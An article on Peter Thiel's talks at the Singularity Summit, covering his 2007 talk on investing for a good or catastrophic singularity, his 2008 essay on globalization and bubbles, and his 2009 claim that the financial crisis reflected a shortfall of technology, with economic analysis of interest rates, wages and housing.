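# Peter Thiel's Singularity Summit talks on economics and the risk of stagnation

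## The Singularity Summit, its host institute and the record of Thiel's talks

The Singularity Summit was an annual conference on artificial intelligence and the long-run future of technology, run from 2006 to 2012 by a small Californian nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, helped start the conference, gave money to the institute, and appeared at the summit in 2006, 2007, 2009 and 2011. While most other speakers talked about computers, brains or ageing, Thiel talked mainly about money and growth: what an investor should do if the future could be either superb or ruinous, why the 2008 financial crisis happened, and what happens to rich societies if new technology arrives too slowly.

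The first Summit took place at Stanford University. The conference stayed in the San Francisco Bay Area through 2008 and then alternated between the two coasts, with New York hosting in 2009 and 2011, according to *Singularity Summit*, an archive page from the host institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, put the 2007 audience at about 600. The next year, a one-day Summit in a San Jose theatre sold out at 500, according to The Daily Grail's *Singularity Summit 2008*. Myers (2009), in *Machine Intelligence*, reported for Forbes that more than 800 people came to New York in 2009. Ticket prices rose faster than attendance. The institute and its sponsors had paid the whole cost of the Stanford event, about $110,000, but a ticket cost $50 in 2007, and a weekend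 in New York cost $498 in 2009.

Accounts differ on who founded the Summit. MIRI lists itself, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The institute's announcement for the third conference, *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), lists Kurzweil, Thiel and Tyler Emerson. The difference is small, since Emerson was the institute's executive director and chaired the event.

In the news release *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, Emerson (2007) wrote that people had "temporary but powerful leverage" over how advanced AI would turn out, and that only a small group of scientists knew the central issues. Emerson listed three long-term goals for the institute: research on safe advanced AI, public understanding of its implications for society, and the education of students who might build up the field. The Summit served the second goal. By 2008 the institute also hoped the Summit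 would raise money, because the earlier ones had done well in the press but badly as fundraisers.

### The basic concepts

The singularity is the point at which technology, usually in the form of smarter-than-human intelligence, changes the world so fast that forecasts based on past trends fail. The term comes from physics, where it describes the centre of a black hole, at which the standard laws break down. The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge applied it to history in 1983, reasoning that people cannot model a future whose main actors are cleverer than they are. A notice on the events site Laughing Squid for the 2008 Summit used the related image of an "event horizon" beyond which present models of the future may stop being reliable.

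An intelligence explosion is one way to get there. Human engineers design today's AI, so human ability limits how fast it improves. Once an AI can do the design work itself, each improvement produces a better designer, which makes the next improvement come sooner. Even people close to the institute disagreed about how sharp this acceleration would be. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder and best-known researcher, argued about it in a long series of blog posts and again in person in 2011. The institute later published the exchange as a book, in which they call the very fast version "foom". Yudkowsky thought a single system might pull far ahead of everything else, while Hanson expected slower gains, spread over many competing projects.

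The institute used the term "Friendly AI" for a very capable AI whose goals would be safe for people even if it became powerful enough to achieve them. At the first Summit, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lectured on AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends.

Speakers at the Summit held different views of the "singularity", and in 2007 Yudkowsky gave a talk sorting them into three schools. Two of these matter most for Thiel. Kurzweil's version predicts steady acceleration. It holds that computing power has doubled at regular intervals for decades and will continue to do so, which makes it possible to forecast dates. Myers reported Kurzweil's forecast that machines would surpass human intelligence by 2029. In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan objected from the Summit stage that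 much of science had hardly moved, citing nuclear fusion, the "war on cancer" and gene therapy. According to *The Singularity will go mainstream*, an attendee's report (Wood, 2008), Kurzweil conceded that not every technology grows exponentially, but held that a field begins to do so once it becomes an information science, as medicine was becoming. The exchange resembles the argument about stagnation that Thiel would later bring to the same audience.

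The institute worried that if an AI's abilities run far ahead of human abilities within a short time, its initial goals may settle what follows, and nobody may get a second try. Michael Vassar, the institute's president in 2009, told Forbes that people in a world after the singularity would be as powerless as jellyfish are now. According to the summary in *Singularity Summit 2009* (Khan, 2009), Anna Salamon said in her talk that year that human-level AI would come fast if it came at all and would be beyond human comprehension. An earlier singularity mostly means earlier benefits on Kurzweil's view, but on the institute's view it could be a catastrophe if nobody has yet worked out how to make the AI friendly.

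Few computer scientists at the time took either picture seriously. Myers quoted Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student at Berkeley, who said that no colleague there or elsewhere had ever mentioned the singularity.

### Thiel in 2007

Thiel came to the subject from finance. He studied philosophy and law at Stanford and traded derivatives for Credit Suisse before investing in PayPal in late 1998 and becoming its interim chief executive. By the time of the second Summit, he had made the first outside investment in Facebook and was running Clarium Capital, a hedge fund (a lightly regulated investment pool for wealthy clients and institutions). The Summit's 2008 announcement also listed him as managing partner of Founders Fund, a venture capital firm.

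The magazine Reason interviewed Thiel between sessions of the 2007 Summit. Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* defines the singularity more loosely than the institute does, as change that accelerates until nobody can extrapolate from the past. Thiel said that computers might bring it about, but so might biotechnology, nanotechnology or the enhancement of human minds, and that any of these might run into natural limits. If Moore's Law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) stopped tomorrow, he said, the AI people hoped for might be centuries away. Thiel declined to put a probability on the singularity because, he said, nobody can assign numbers to an event that happens once. He added that nobody could have calculated the odds of a communist revolution in the early twentieth century either, but people would still have been right to worry about one.

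So Thiel was already treating the singularity as something that might not arrive, whereas Kurzweil had forecast dates for it. Thiel agreed with the institute that it could go well or badly. *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007* (2007), a blog written from the hall, reports that Thiel opened the conference by saying the new century would be far greater than the last, or far more terrible, or both. Thiel used the phrase "good singularity" for the outcome in which the change goes well and brings very fast growth.

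### What Thiel gave, and what survives of it

MIRI's archive has eight items with Thiel's name on them. All eight come with a sound recording, and three also have a transcript.

| Summit | Item | Surviving form in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Introduction, with Todd Davies and Tyler Emerson | Audio |
| 2007 | Welcome and introduction, with Emerson | Audio |
| 2007 | "Financial markets and the Singularity" | Audio and transcript |
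| 2007 | Panel with J. Storrs Hall and Charles L. Harper, Jr. | Audio |
| 2009 | "Macroeconomics and singularity" | Audio |
| 2009 | "Changing the world", panel with Yudkowsky and the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey | Audio and transcript |
| 2009 | "Venture capitalism", panel whose other members appear as Rose and Gorenberg | Audio |
| 2011 | "Back to the future" | Audio and transcript |

Three of these are full talks and form the core of Thiel's case: the 2007 talk on investing, the 2009 talk on the financial crisis and the 2011 talk on stagnation. Thiel may also have done a little more in 2006 than the table shows. An advance notice, Foresight Institute's *Reserve now for Summit with Drexler, Kurzweil, Hofstadter, Thiel, Jurvetson, etc*, listed Thiel and the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson as moderators of a panel at Stanford, and the archive has two panel recordings from that year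 with no names attached. There is nothing by Thiel from 2010. In 2012 a group of Thiel Fellows, young people whose projects Thiel's foundation funded, ran a session, but Thiel is not among the speakers.

Volunteers typed up many of the Summit talks, and their transcripts should be read with some caution. In a discussion under an index of the videos, *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, one volunteer described rewording Bostrom's lecture to almost a third of its length and asked whether anyone would want the same for other talks. Later transcripts look more careful. The one for Vinge (2012), in *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, names two transcribers and keeps the moderator's introduction. Written extracts from Thiel's 2007 talk were circulating by September 2008, three years before the volunteers' discussion. They read like ordinary speech, with hesitations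 and restarts, so there is no particular reason to suspect that anyone condensed them.

The archive has no transcript of Thiel's 2009 talk, which probably contained his most original argument at the Summit. McCabe (2009), in *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009*, announced Thiel as a speaker for the event on 3 and 4 October at the 92nd Street Y in New York. Readers without the recording depend on notes taken in the hall. The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, blogged the talk live, and its notes suggest that Thiel spoke for about half of a forty-minute slot and left the rest for questions. *Singularity Summit Coverage*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank friendly to human enhancement, describes the opening, in which Thiel asked the audience to vote on which of seven threats to humanity was the greatest.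 Khan and Myers wrote shorter accounts.

These writers had different sympathies, which makes their agreement useful as evidence. The New Atlantis blogger made fun of the argument with a poker joke but still called the thesis fascinating, while the IEET reporter voted in earnest for the option Thiel was leading up to. The New Atlantis and Myers give the central premise, that all forms of credit are claims on the future, in almost the same words, so Thiel very likely put it that way. A phrase that appears in only one set of notes is weaker evidence, because all the writers were condensing what they heard.

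Audio and video recordings of the talks have long been public. The New Atlantis reported that most of the 2009 videos were online and called Thiel's one of the best. The podcast Thiel Talks carries the panel with Yudkowsky and de Grey.

### The 2008 Summit

Some sources make it look as though Thiel also spoke in 2008. KurzweilAI's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008* (2008) reported the line-up on 29 August, and the institute's full announcement lists Thiel among 21 speakers for 25 October in San Jose. Clarium Capital was listed first among the partners. In the comments under the announcement, a reader wrote that Thiel and another donor, Brian Cartmell, would add two dollars for every dollar spent on tickets. A correction then said that the two-for-one match was real and Thiel was one of the donors, but that Cartmell was not one at that time.

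MIRI's archive for that year has no talk by Thiel. It includes 17 of the 21 people announced, and also omits Yudkowsky, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the roboticist Ruzena Bajcsy. The volunteers' index has the same 17, but it is probably not independent confirmation. Both lists give the Intel executive Justin Rattner's talk the same garbled title, "Intel and the continuous of Moore's law", so one probably derives from the other or both from a common source. Neither list is complete for every year. The archive, for example, omits a 2010 debate between two neuroscientists that the index includes.

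Reports from attendees are better evidence. Wood's long account describes the contributions of twelve speakers and adds a thirteenth, the investor Esther Dyson, in reply to a reader, but does not include Thiel. Thiel is also absent from *Singularity Summit 2008*, a short report by one of the day's speakers (Modha, 2008), and from the main points that The Daily Grail passed on from the website Singularity Hub. Each of these accounts is selective, and Wood omits four people who certainly took part. But the Summit took place less than six weeks after Lehman Brothers collapsed, so a talk about markets by a well-known hedge fund manager would have been memorable. Wood does describe a talk on investment, but it was by James Miller, an economist at Smith College, who argued that people who expect a singularity within 20 or 30 years will avoid tying up their money for long periods.

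A mislabelled video adds to the confusion. Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* links to a recording of Thiel and tells readers to ignore the wrong year in the video's title, because the talk dates from 2007. Axios does not say which year the title gives. Listeners were discussing a recording of the talk online in November 2007, eleven months before the San Jose meeting, which confirms the date. A Summit talk by Thiel on investing that is labelled "2008" is most likely the 2007 talk.

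Thiel most likely agreed to speak in 2008, helped to pay for the event and did not give a talk. None of these sources mentions a cancellation, and he could have been in the audience without anyone recording it. He did publish an essay on the subject that year, "The Optimistic Thought Experiment", which appeared months before the crash and develops at length the ideas he had sketched in his 2007 talk.

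## The 2007 talk and the 2008 essay: investing when the future may end

Thiel gave the talk "Financial markets and the Singularity" on Sunday 9 September 2007, the second morning of that year's Summit. Emerson had advertised it as a presentation of Thiel's new ideas on the subject. The talk was about where someone who takes the singularity seriously should invest.

### The argument of the talk

Investors often picture the possible futures as a bell curve, with most of the probability in the middle and almost none at the ends. Thiel said that the curve for the whole world has much fatter tails, with very good and very bad outcomes both likelier and more extreme than people think. A financial model that assumes a bell curve treats extreme events as practically impossible. In the essay that the Hoover Institution (2008) published the next year, Thiel gave the example of Long-Term Capital Management,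 a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. It was ruined by a price move of 20 standard deviations, which its models implied would not happen in a trillion times the history of the universe.

Thiel said that the singularity would bring either the biggest boom ever or, probably, the destruction of the whole world, according to *Peter Thiel Explains How to Invest in the Singularity* (2007), a news report of the talk.

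Nobody can profit from the second outcome. Thiel said an investor could bury gold coins somewhere remote, but after the end of the world there would be nothing to buy with them, and some human or robot would probably have taken them. Axios quotes him as saying that people who predict the end of the world will not make much money even if they are right.

Thiel concluded that investors who believe in the singularity have no choice but to bet on its going well, and that the most aggressive bets on it would be the best investments. He expected a single company or team to end up worth more than everything else put together. The investor should therefore own that company or, failing that, another asset that would rise in value along with it. Axios suggests San Francisco property as one such asset.

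The advice does not depend on how likely the good case is. On this reasoning, an investor should buy the same things whether the chance of ruin seems to be 10 percent or 90 percent.

### Booms as mistaken bets

Thiel used the same idea to explain why markets had become so unstable. If only one kind of asset will pay off, and nobody knows which, investors will rush into each candidate and out again when it disappoints. Thiel therefore expected unprecedented manias, booms and busts. Standard theory predicted that markets would become smoother as information improved, with shares rising 6 or 7 percent a year, but Thiel said that the previous 25 to 30 years had matched his prediction instead.

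Japan in the 1980s was one of Thiel's main examples. Investors saw the country as the leader in technology, partly because of its "fifth generation" AI programme, and management textbooks explained how Japanese companies were going to run the world. Thiel told the audience that at the 1989 peak the Japanese stock market was worth more than all others combined. This was an overstatement, and in the essay he put it at almost half of the world total, citing The Economist.

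Thiel was more generous about the internet boom, suggesting that March 2000, when technology shares peaked, may have been a moment of clarity as well as madness. In his view, investors could see that much of the old economy would be doomed within 20 or 30 years, and they put their money into what looked like the only way out. He saw the enthusiasm for outer space in the late 1960s as a similar bet. He guessed that the next real boom would be something nobody was expecting.

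Thiel accepted that most booms would turn out to be fake, but argued that they could not all be. "One of them is going to be real," he said, "or the world is going to come to an end." This leaves out a third possibility, which Thiel allowed for in his interview with Reason: the singularity does not arrive and the world carries on. In that case every boom could be fake. The theory is also very elastic. Thiel counted globalization as a proxy for the singularity, which let him include Japanese shares and emerging markets, and it is hard to think of a popular investment that could not qualify in some such way. (In his 2009 talk he blamed the financial crisis on a shortfall of technology and forecast that there would be no more bubbles.)

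### "The Optimistic Thought Experiment"

The essay came out in the February/March 2008 issue of Policy Review, Hoover's journal, according to Foresight Institute's *Peter Thiel on technology and globalization*. Its reasoning closely follows the talk's, but in the essay everything depends on globalization instead of the singularity.

Thiel opened with a passage from the Gospel of Luke about Noah's flood. He wrote that science was supposed to free people from religious fears about the end of the world, but that since 1914, and especially since 1945, it has given them new reasons for such fears. His clearest example was nuclear weapons. Five declared nuclear states had kept an uneasy balance during the Cold War, and Thiel asked what would happen with 20 or 50. Meanwhile, share prices kept rising as if such risks did not affect them.

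Thiel defined a "secular apocalypse" as a world in which capitalism fails. The definition covers human extinction and also wars and crises bad enough to push rich countries into fascism or anarchy. Since betting on such an outcome loses money whether or not it happens, he asked instead what would have to happen for the world to avoid it, and which investments would then do surprisingly well.

Thiel concluded that globalization would have to succeed. He argued that no movement against it can have a coherent programme for the whole world, and that few people will choose to give up its benefits. It can therefore end only by accident or miscalculation, in a world war that modern weapons would make catastrophic. But globalization can also go wrong by ending in worldwide anarchy or worldwide tyranny. In his view, the best future follows a "straight and narrow path" between the two, which is narrow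 because destructive technology is spreading and human nature is hard to improve. He thought investors have to bet on that path because no other future contains good investments.

The step from failed globalization to world war is weaker than the rest. Near the end of the essay, Thiel predicted a retreat from globalization and warned readers not to confuse it with the end of the world. That leaves room for a middle outcome in which trade shrinks, many investments do badly and some do well.

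Thiel then retold the history of finance on this basis, claiming that almost every bubble was a mistake about the probability that globalization would succeed. In 1720 French investors bid up shares in the Mississippi Company because of hopes for Louisiana, which had a few thousand French inhabitants. That same year British investors bought into the South Sea Company, whose prospects depended on trade with Spanish America, until the king of Spain refused to open the ports. In the 1920s investors chose radio, which seemed likely to bring the world together. Shares in the radio company RCA later lost over 97 percent of their value, while the Dow Jones index lost about 88 percent. He thought the recent bubbles in Japan, the internet, property and China were all parts of one "Great Boom", which would prove to be either no bubble at all or the last and greatest one.

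Thiel did not advise buying whatever was fashionable, and he expected all the bubbles of the day to burst in every possible future. He distinguished China from "China", by which he meant the shares on offer to outsiders, who could expect to do worse than Communist Party insiders. He made the same distinction between technology and "technology", such as an online pet food shop. He also saw no need to hurry, because if a country really has 20 years of growth ahead, a buyer who waits a year still gets most of the gain.

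Thiel warned near the beginning that thought experiments are "notoriously misleading", because no evidence can refute them. In a footnote he added that nobody can directly measure the chance of successful globalization, much as he had told Reason about the singularity. The warning applies especially to his reading of share prices. He described markets as complacent, but also took their extreme valuations as an indirect sign of how narrow the path had become. If both calm and desperate investors pay high prices, nobody can tell from the prices which group is buying.

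The talk and the essay both use the example of worthless gold, discuss the Japanese boom and reconsider March 2000. Only the talk focuses on smarter-than-human intelligence and the company that might own it. The essay adds a definition of ruin, an account of three centuries of bubbles and a numerical argument about what a share is worth.

### How a price can hide the danger

In the essay, Thiel imagined a share that would be worth $100 if globalization succeeded, with a one in ten chance of success. In theory the share should sell for $10, but it is worth $100 in every world where investors survive. Thiel asked whether it would make sense to pay more than $10, even up to $100, and suggested that buyers who saw no alternative might do so.

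Selling insurance against worldwide catastrophe is the same bet in reverse. If the insurer survives, it will probably keep much of the premium, whether or not it judged the risk correctly. Thiel noted that Warren Buffett had moved his company, Berkshire Hathaway, towards insurance and reinsurance.

A simpler hypothetical case illustrates when the argument holds. An asset pays 300 if the world survives and nothing if it ends, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The expected payoff is 150. But a buyer whose other savings would also be useless if the world ended may consider only the outcome in which money is useful, and pay up to 300. The buyer would pay the same if there were no danger, so the danger can't be inferred from the price.

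The buyer can also spend the money now, however, and that spending keeps its value even if the world ends later. The table compares the asset with a bond that pays 1 at the same future date. It assumes that people are not impatient and that, if the world survives, an extra unit of money will be worth as much to them then as it is today.

| Chance of ruin | Asset's price in today's goods | Bond's price in today's goods | Asset's price in bonds | Interest on the bond over the whole period |
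|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1 | 300 | 0% |
| One half | 150 | 0.50 | 300 | 100% |
| Nine tenths | 30 | 0.10 | 300 | 900% |

The asset costs 300 bonds however likely ruin is, because ruin wipes out both. Thiel was right about that. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) prove more generally that the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay out at the same date depends only on beliefs about worlds where money still matters. But as the danger grows, the bond's price falls and the interest rate rises, so the danger still affects the choice between saving and spending.

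Even if savers notice the danger, no single investor earns much by reducing it, because the benefit goes to everyone. Thiel gave Reason magazine a similar explanation for funding the Singularity Institute. He preferred to give to causes that had no market mechanism and whose benefits were spread across humanity and might take 20 to 40 years to arrive.

### Disasters that leave money useful

Most disasters do not kill everyone. After a depression or a limited war, people still need food and shelter, and savings matter more because everybody is poorer. Suppose instead that the bad half of the future is a depression in which the asset pays nothing, the bond still pays, and an extra unit of money is worth three times as much as in good times. The asset is still worth 150 in today's goods, but the bond is now worth 2 (half of 1 plus half of 3). A sensible buyer would give only 75 bonds for the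 asset, a quarter of what Thiel's reasoning allows.

His definition of a secular apocalypse does not distinguish between these cases. Gold is useless after extinction, but it might be very useful to someone escaping from a fascist state. Thiel recognised the problem in a footnote on insurance, which includes the case of a surprise nuclear attack that causes insurers serious losses, which governments soften. The essay also compares the end of the world with the "personal apocalypse" of Americans who reach retirement without savings and gamble on house prices. The comparison may explain why people gamble, but those who lose will still be alive and will need the money.

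Partial disasters can even reverse the reason for buying AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who fear that AI will displace their own consumption and hold AI shares as protection. (Chen wrote the preface and AI agents generated the rest of the paper.) These investors want the shares to pay off in the bad case, whereas Thiel's investors buy because they can ignore that case. A high valuation for an AI company is consistent with either motive.

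### What interest rates should show

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that expecting AI to cause either an economic boom or human extinction should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation). People who expect to be much richer later, or to die, have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer more to attract savings.

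The standard formula for the real interest rate, known as the Ramsey rule, is *r = ρ + m + γg*. Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *m* is the yearly chance that they will not be there to spend their savings, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *γ* is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Chow and colleagues define a good outcome as growth above 30 percent a year. If *γ* is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 30 percent adds 28 percentage points to the interest rate. A 50 percent chance of ruin spread evenly over 30 years adds about 2.3 points, and the 90 percent chance in Thiel's example adds about 8.

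Chow, Halperin and Mazlish agree with Thiel that share prices are a poor guide. Fear of extinction lowers them, while expected growth raises future profits but also raises the interest rate at which investors discount those profits. Long-term interest rates should be a clearer guide. In the January 2023 post that began their project, they observed that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. The latest version of their paper, "Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates", dates from June 2026. As Andrews and Farboodi summarise it, medium-term real rates are higher in countries with higher expected or realised growth, but greater uncertainty about the future can lower rates by making people save as a precaution.

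Markets can still be slow to correct themselves here. Someone sure that the end is near can borrow and spend, but being right will not make them rich, and one person's spending does not move world interest rates. They profit only if other savers come to agree soon enough for bond prices to fall before the world ends. Much the same applies to a very good singularity, since money matters less to people who already have everything they want. This complicates Thiel's argument, which treated the good case as the one in which investments pay off.

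Other economists dispute the link between growth and interest rates. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that growth can take different forms. If much of it consists of new products, for example, extra money may keep its value to people who are already rich, and they may go on saving. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model in which AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent while the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the model, the gains go to people who own risky assets, while those who buy safe bonds may become poorer and save more. Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) had reached the opposite result, in which a race to own wealth before AI arrives pushes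 rates up. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still being asked why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth had not shown up in interest rates.

Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The pattern holds when any one date is removed, but removing certain sets of two or three makes it statistically insignificant.

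A simple version of the interest-rate argument predicts the opposite. Under the Ramsey rule, the falls would mean that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth or worry less about an extreme outcome. In the second case, investors' estimate of the yearly chance of such an outcome would have to drop by about 0.1 percentage points with each release, or nearly 3 points over all 30, which Andrews and Farboodi find surprisingly large. They think the falls could instead be due to Maresca's mechanism, extra saving by the rich, or greater confidence that the US government will pay its debts.

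They also used the cancellation in the table above as a test. Ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds that mature in the same year are equally worthless if the world ends, so a change in the chance of ruin alone should not affect the ratio of their prices. Around the releases, the ratio moved at long maturities, which means investors were also revising their beliefs about futures in which money still matters.

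## The 2009 talk: the financial crisis as a shortfall of technology

Thiel gave "Macroeconomics and singularity" in New York on 4 October 2009, about a year after the collapse of Lehman Brothers. He began by listing seven dangers and asking the audience to raise their hands for the ones that worried them. Two reporters estimated the votes: Ari Schulman, whom *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009) names as the New Atlantis blogger, and Ronald Bailey, in Reason's *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?*

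| Danger | The New Atlantis | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Robots kill everyone | 10% | 5% |
| Terrorists or accidents release an engineered disease | 30% | 30% |
| Self-copying nanomachines eat all organic matter | no estimate | 5% |
| A Middle Eastern war escalates (in Bailey's version, a nuclear war between Israel and Iran that goes global) | 20% | 25% |
| A totalitarian state uses technology to control people | 15% | 10% |
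| Runaway global warming | no estimate | 5% |
| The singularity takes too long to happen | 30% | 30% |

Bailey's figures add up to 110 percent and Schulman's five figures add up to 105, so some people probably voted more than once. The audience laughed and applauded at the last option, which Thiel said was perhaps the most dangerous of all. At most a tenth of the room voted for killer robots, the danger closest to the one the host institute existed to prevent.

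### From credit to technology

Thiel started with the nature of credit. As Myers paraphrased him, a bank lends because it expects, based on past growth, that the borrower will have more money later. A pension, like a loan, is a claim on income that nobody has earned yet. People can keep most of these promises if the economy grows as expected, but otherwise they owe more than they can pay, and a credit crisis follows.

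Thiel next argued that rich countries depend on new technology for their growth. In Khan's summary, economic projections assume innovation, which raises productivity (output per hour of work), which raises national income. Thiel thought innovation had fallen short, and suggested looking at 1950s science fiction to see how little the world had changed. He concluded that the country was in a technology crisis, and that calling it a housing or credit crisis missed the cause. He thought global stability depended on a good singularity, which Bailey quotes him as calling "the most important social, political, economic, and technological issue confronting us".

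In an invented example, a country has an income of 100, which everyone expects to grow by 3 percent a year for 30 years, to about 243. So people make promises worth 30 percent of the expected income, or about 73. The table shows what happens if growth turns out differently.

| Yearly growth | Income after 30 years | Share needed to keep the promises | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 243 | 30% | 170 |
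| 2% | 181 | 40% | 108 |
| 1% | 135 | 54% | 62 |
| None | 100 | 73% | 27 |

At 1 percent growth the country is richer than when it started, but the people who pay have only 62 left, compared with the 70 they would have kept after handing over 30 percent of the original income. Either they accept having less, or the people who were promised the money lose some of it.

The example depends on promises of a fixed amount. Shares are claims on the future too, but if profits are lower than expected, dividends fall and nobody has to default. A pension linked to wages also adjusts by itself. The shortfall also builds up slowly. After two years of 1 percent growth, income is only about 4 percent lower than people expected, and many of the mortgages that failed in 2007 and 2008 were only a year or two old. For slow growth to cause a sudden crisis, people must abruptly change their minds about the distant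 future, or borrowers must be so deep in debt that a small shortfall ruins them.

Thiel also warned that without fast growth Americans might have to save 40 percent of their incomes and retire at 80. Bailey gives no calculation for these figures, but the 40 percent is easy to reproduce. Someone who works from 20 to 65, lives to 95 and wants to spend the same amount every year needs to save about 17 percent of their income if savings earn 3 percent after inflation, and 40 percent if savings earn nothing. Retiring at 80 would cut that 40 percent to 20, so on these assumptions Americans who retired at 80 would not also have to save 40 percent.

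### Earlier and later versions of the thesis

Fortune's *Peter Thiel's contrarian strategy* (2014) dates what became known as Thiel's "tech stagnation thesis" to about 2008. He had worked out his full argument about the crisis by 23 October 2008, when he gave the interview site Big Think four explanations for the bubbles and busts of recent decades. The first three were reckless lenders, reckless borrowers, and a political system that loosens regulation in booms and tightens it in busts. The fourth, which he called his "own personal hobbyhorse", was that science and technology had produced too little real growth. He thought the technology bubble of the late 1990s was the central one, because if technology was not going to progress exponentially, "nothing else made sense". People could still borrow to buy houses, he argued, but without real growth house prices would eventually fall.

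Thiel sounded more conventional in other recordings from the same day. In Big Think's *Peter Thiel on what the decline of hedge funds means*, he blamed "extremely excessive leverage", meaning that firms had borrowed too much relative to their own money. He said the problem was with investment banks, retail banks, subprime lenders and perhaps insurers, and that most hedge funds had not borrowed excessively. In Big Think's *How Peter Thiel foresaw the economic crisis*, he described people speculating on a fifth house in Las Vegas and called the housing bubble crazier than the technology bubble, which had at least begun with something real.

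A month later, in an interview that the Hoover Institution published as *Government, Economic Growth, and Speculative Investing with Peter Thiel* (2008), he combined the two lines of thought. According to Hoover's summary, he blamed the crisis on government entanglement in the economy, made worse by engines of growth that were weaker than expected. He distinguished extensive growth, such as the spread of free trade, from intensive growth, which comes from technology, and thought the United States had too little of both.

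Thiel still gave the conventional explanation after the Summit. In December 2009 he told Big Think that the crisis had come from hidden leverage at large banks, the insurer AIG and, worst of all, the government-backed mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. This is compatible with his Summit talk if leverage explains how the crisis happened and technology explains why so many of the bets went bad. In that case, though, it was a credit crisis as well as a technology crisis, and his claim at the Summit was too strong.

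### Wages and hours since 1973

Thiel's evidence for the shortfall was that American wages, after inflation, had not risen since 1973, while Americans worked many more hours a year. People had once expected working hours to fall. In the October 2008 interview he cited the French writer Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber, who predicted in 1967 that by 2000 Americans would work seven hours a day, four days a week, with 13 weeks of holiday, or 1,092 hours a year.

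The wage claim is right by one common official measure. In the government's payroll survey, private-sector workers below management level earned about $4.14 an hour in 1973 and about $18 in 2008. The consumer price index rose almost fivefold, so an hour's pay bought about 10 percent less. But the price index for personal consumption in the national accounts, which allows for shoppers switching to cheaper goods, rose only about fourfold, so by that measure an hour's pay bought roughly 10 percent more.

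Neither figure includes benefits. A reader of The New Atlantis pointed this out in a comment on Schulman's report, and said that total employment costs per employee had risen 17 percent in four years. That figure apparently isn't adjusted for inflation, which would account for much of the increase. But employers' spending on health insurance and other benefits grew faster than wages, so Thiel's comparison understates the rise in total pay.

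Even a completely flat typical wage would not show that technology had stalled. *Productivity Swings and Housing Prices* (Kahn 2009), a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, puts productivity growth at nearly 3 percent a year before the slowdown of the 1970s and under 1.5 percent after it. At 1.4 percent a year, output per hour would still rise by 63 percent between 1973 and 2008, and growth was faster than that for several years after 1997. Much of the gain went to benefits and to high earners, which is a matter of how the country divided its income. The productivity slowdown is better evidence for Thiel than wages are, because output per hour would have risen by 181 percent over the same period if it had grown at 3 percent a year.

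Thiel was wrong about hours if he meant hours per worker. The same reader gave an average of 1,888 hours a year in 1973 and 1,792 in 2008. The payroll survey also shows the average week falling from about 37 hours to under 34. Thiel may have been thinking of families, which did work more, because more and more married women took jobs until the mid-1990s. The 2008 average is still 700 hours more than Servan-Schreiber predicted.

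### The standard account of the crisis

Most economists explain the crisis through housing and finance. Lenders gave mortgages to people who could afford them only if house prices kept rising. Banks and other firms bought these loans with mostly borrowed money, so a firm with $3 of its own for every $100 of assets would be insolvent if those assets lost 4 percent of their value. Much of the borrowing was short-term, and when house prices fell, the firms' lenders refused to renew their loans, which was in effect a bank run.

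This account explains the timing of the collapse much better than Thiel's, because slow technological progress over decades cannot explain why so many institutions failed almost at once. In the December 2009 interview, Thiel said he had known the system was fragile but was surprised that the institutions all failed "more or less, in one week".

Technology could still have helped inflate house prices, and Kahn's paper makes the best case that it did. Kahn finds that productivity growth sped up in 1997 and slowed in 2004, but that the slowdown didn't show in the official data until the government revised them in August 2007. Until then, buyers and lenders had reason to expect incomes to grow quickly. Because land is limited and people don't cut back much on housing when it gets more expensive, a modest change in expected income can change house prices a lot. After the revision, Kahn's forecast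 of productivity growth over the next five years fell by about one percentage point.

That change is small compared with the rise in home prices it has to explain. One percentage point less growth for five years lowers expected income by about 5 percent, while existing-home prices had risen by 66 percent on one index and by more than 90 percent on another. New-home prices also peaked in the first quarter of 2007, months before the revision. Kahn responds that prices can reflect what many people notice about their own incomes before it shows up in statistics. The paper treats productivity as a factor alongside credit conditions, perhaps equal in importance.

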